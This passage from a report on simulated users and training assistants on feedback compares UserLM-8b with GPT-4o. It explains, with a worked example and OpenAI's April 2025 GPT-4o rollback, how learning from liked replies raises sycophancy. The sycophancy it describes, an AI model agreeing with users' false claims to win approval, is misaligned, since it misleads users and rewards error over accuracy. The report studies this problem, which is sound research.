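| | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 94.0% | 94.6% | 74.4% |
| Words repeated from the summary | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Average probability, from an AI-text detector, that a person wrote the message | 90.2% | 80.2% | 3.3% |

People may be worse than the detector at spotting simulated conversations. In *LLM Roleplay*, Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych (2025) had models play users with given backgrounds and goals, then showed judges one simulated conversation and one real one. The judges often couldn't tell which was real. But the real participants also had goals written by the researchers, which may have made their messages more alike and more complete than usual.

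Artificial users make assistants' weaknesses easier to see. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of programming and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b revealed somewhat less of each task, so some of that drop may have come from missing information rather than realistic wording. It also added requirements, such as a name for the program's function, far more often than GPT-4o did.

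Naous and colleagues also tested whether a simulated user would drop its question when the assistant said it didn't know the answer and suggested another topic. UserLM-8b stuck to its question 95% of the time. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the standard assistant built on the same base model, did so 78% of the time when told to play a user. One base model can therefore become more stubborn or more accommodating depending on its later training. A likely reason is that UserLM-8b learned to write users' turns and Llama 3 8B Instruct learned to write the assistant's, though their training also differed in many other ways.

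Naous and colleagues suggest using such models to generate practice conversations for assistants. This could expose an assistant to vague requests and late corrections without copying ChatGPT's replies. But UserLM-8b was trained on messages people wrote to ChatGPT, so it may reproduce habits that suit that assistant.

Learning from replies that users liked is riskier than learning from their messages. One participant in the *MonitrLLM* pilot sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, while noting that about 10% of what the model wrote was inaccurate. Users who don't notice the errors would have even less reason to give a low rating. Sharma and colleagues also found a preference for agreement in human feedback, which adds to the risk.

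A made-up example shows how selection alone could increase sycophancy. Suppose 100 users make a false claim, and the assistant agrees with 40 and corrects 60. Users like 80% of the agreeing replies and half of the corrections. If the developer trains only on the replies that users liked, the new training data contains 32 agreeing replies and 30 corrections. Agreement has risen from 40% of the original replies to 52% of the training data, even though the developer didn't intend to reward it.

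Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

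Users' private reactions may be a better guide than their ratings, because they can show what was wrong with a reply. Jin and colleagues used participants' notes to rewrite replies, and report that the rewrites were useful for training personalised assistants. The traveller who found the checklist generic had a fair complaint, and a reply about the conference would have been more helpful and no less accurate. A user who is annoyed at being corrected may leave a similar note, so someone still has to check the facts before a developer trains on the rewritten reply.
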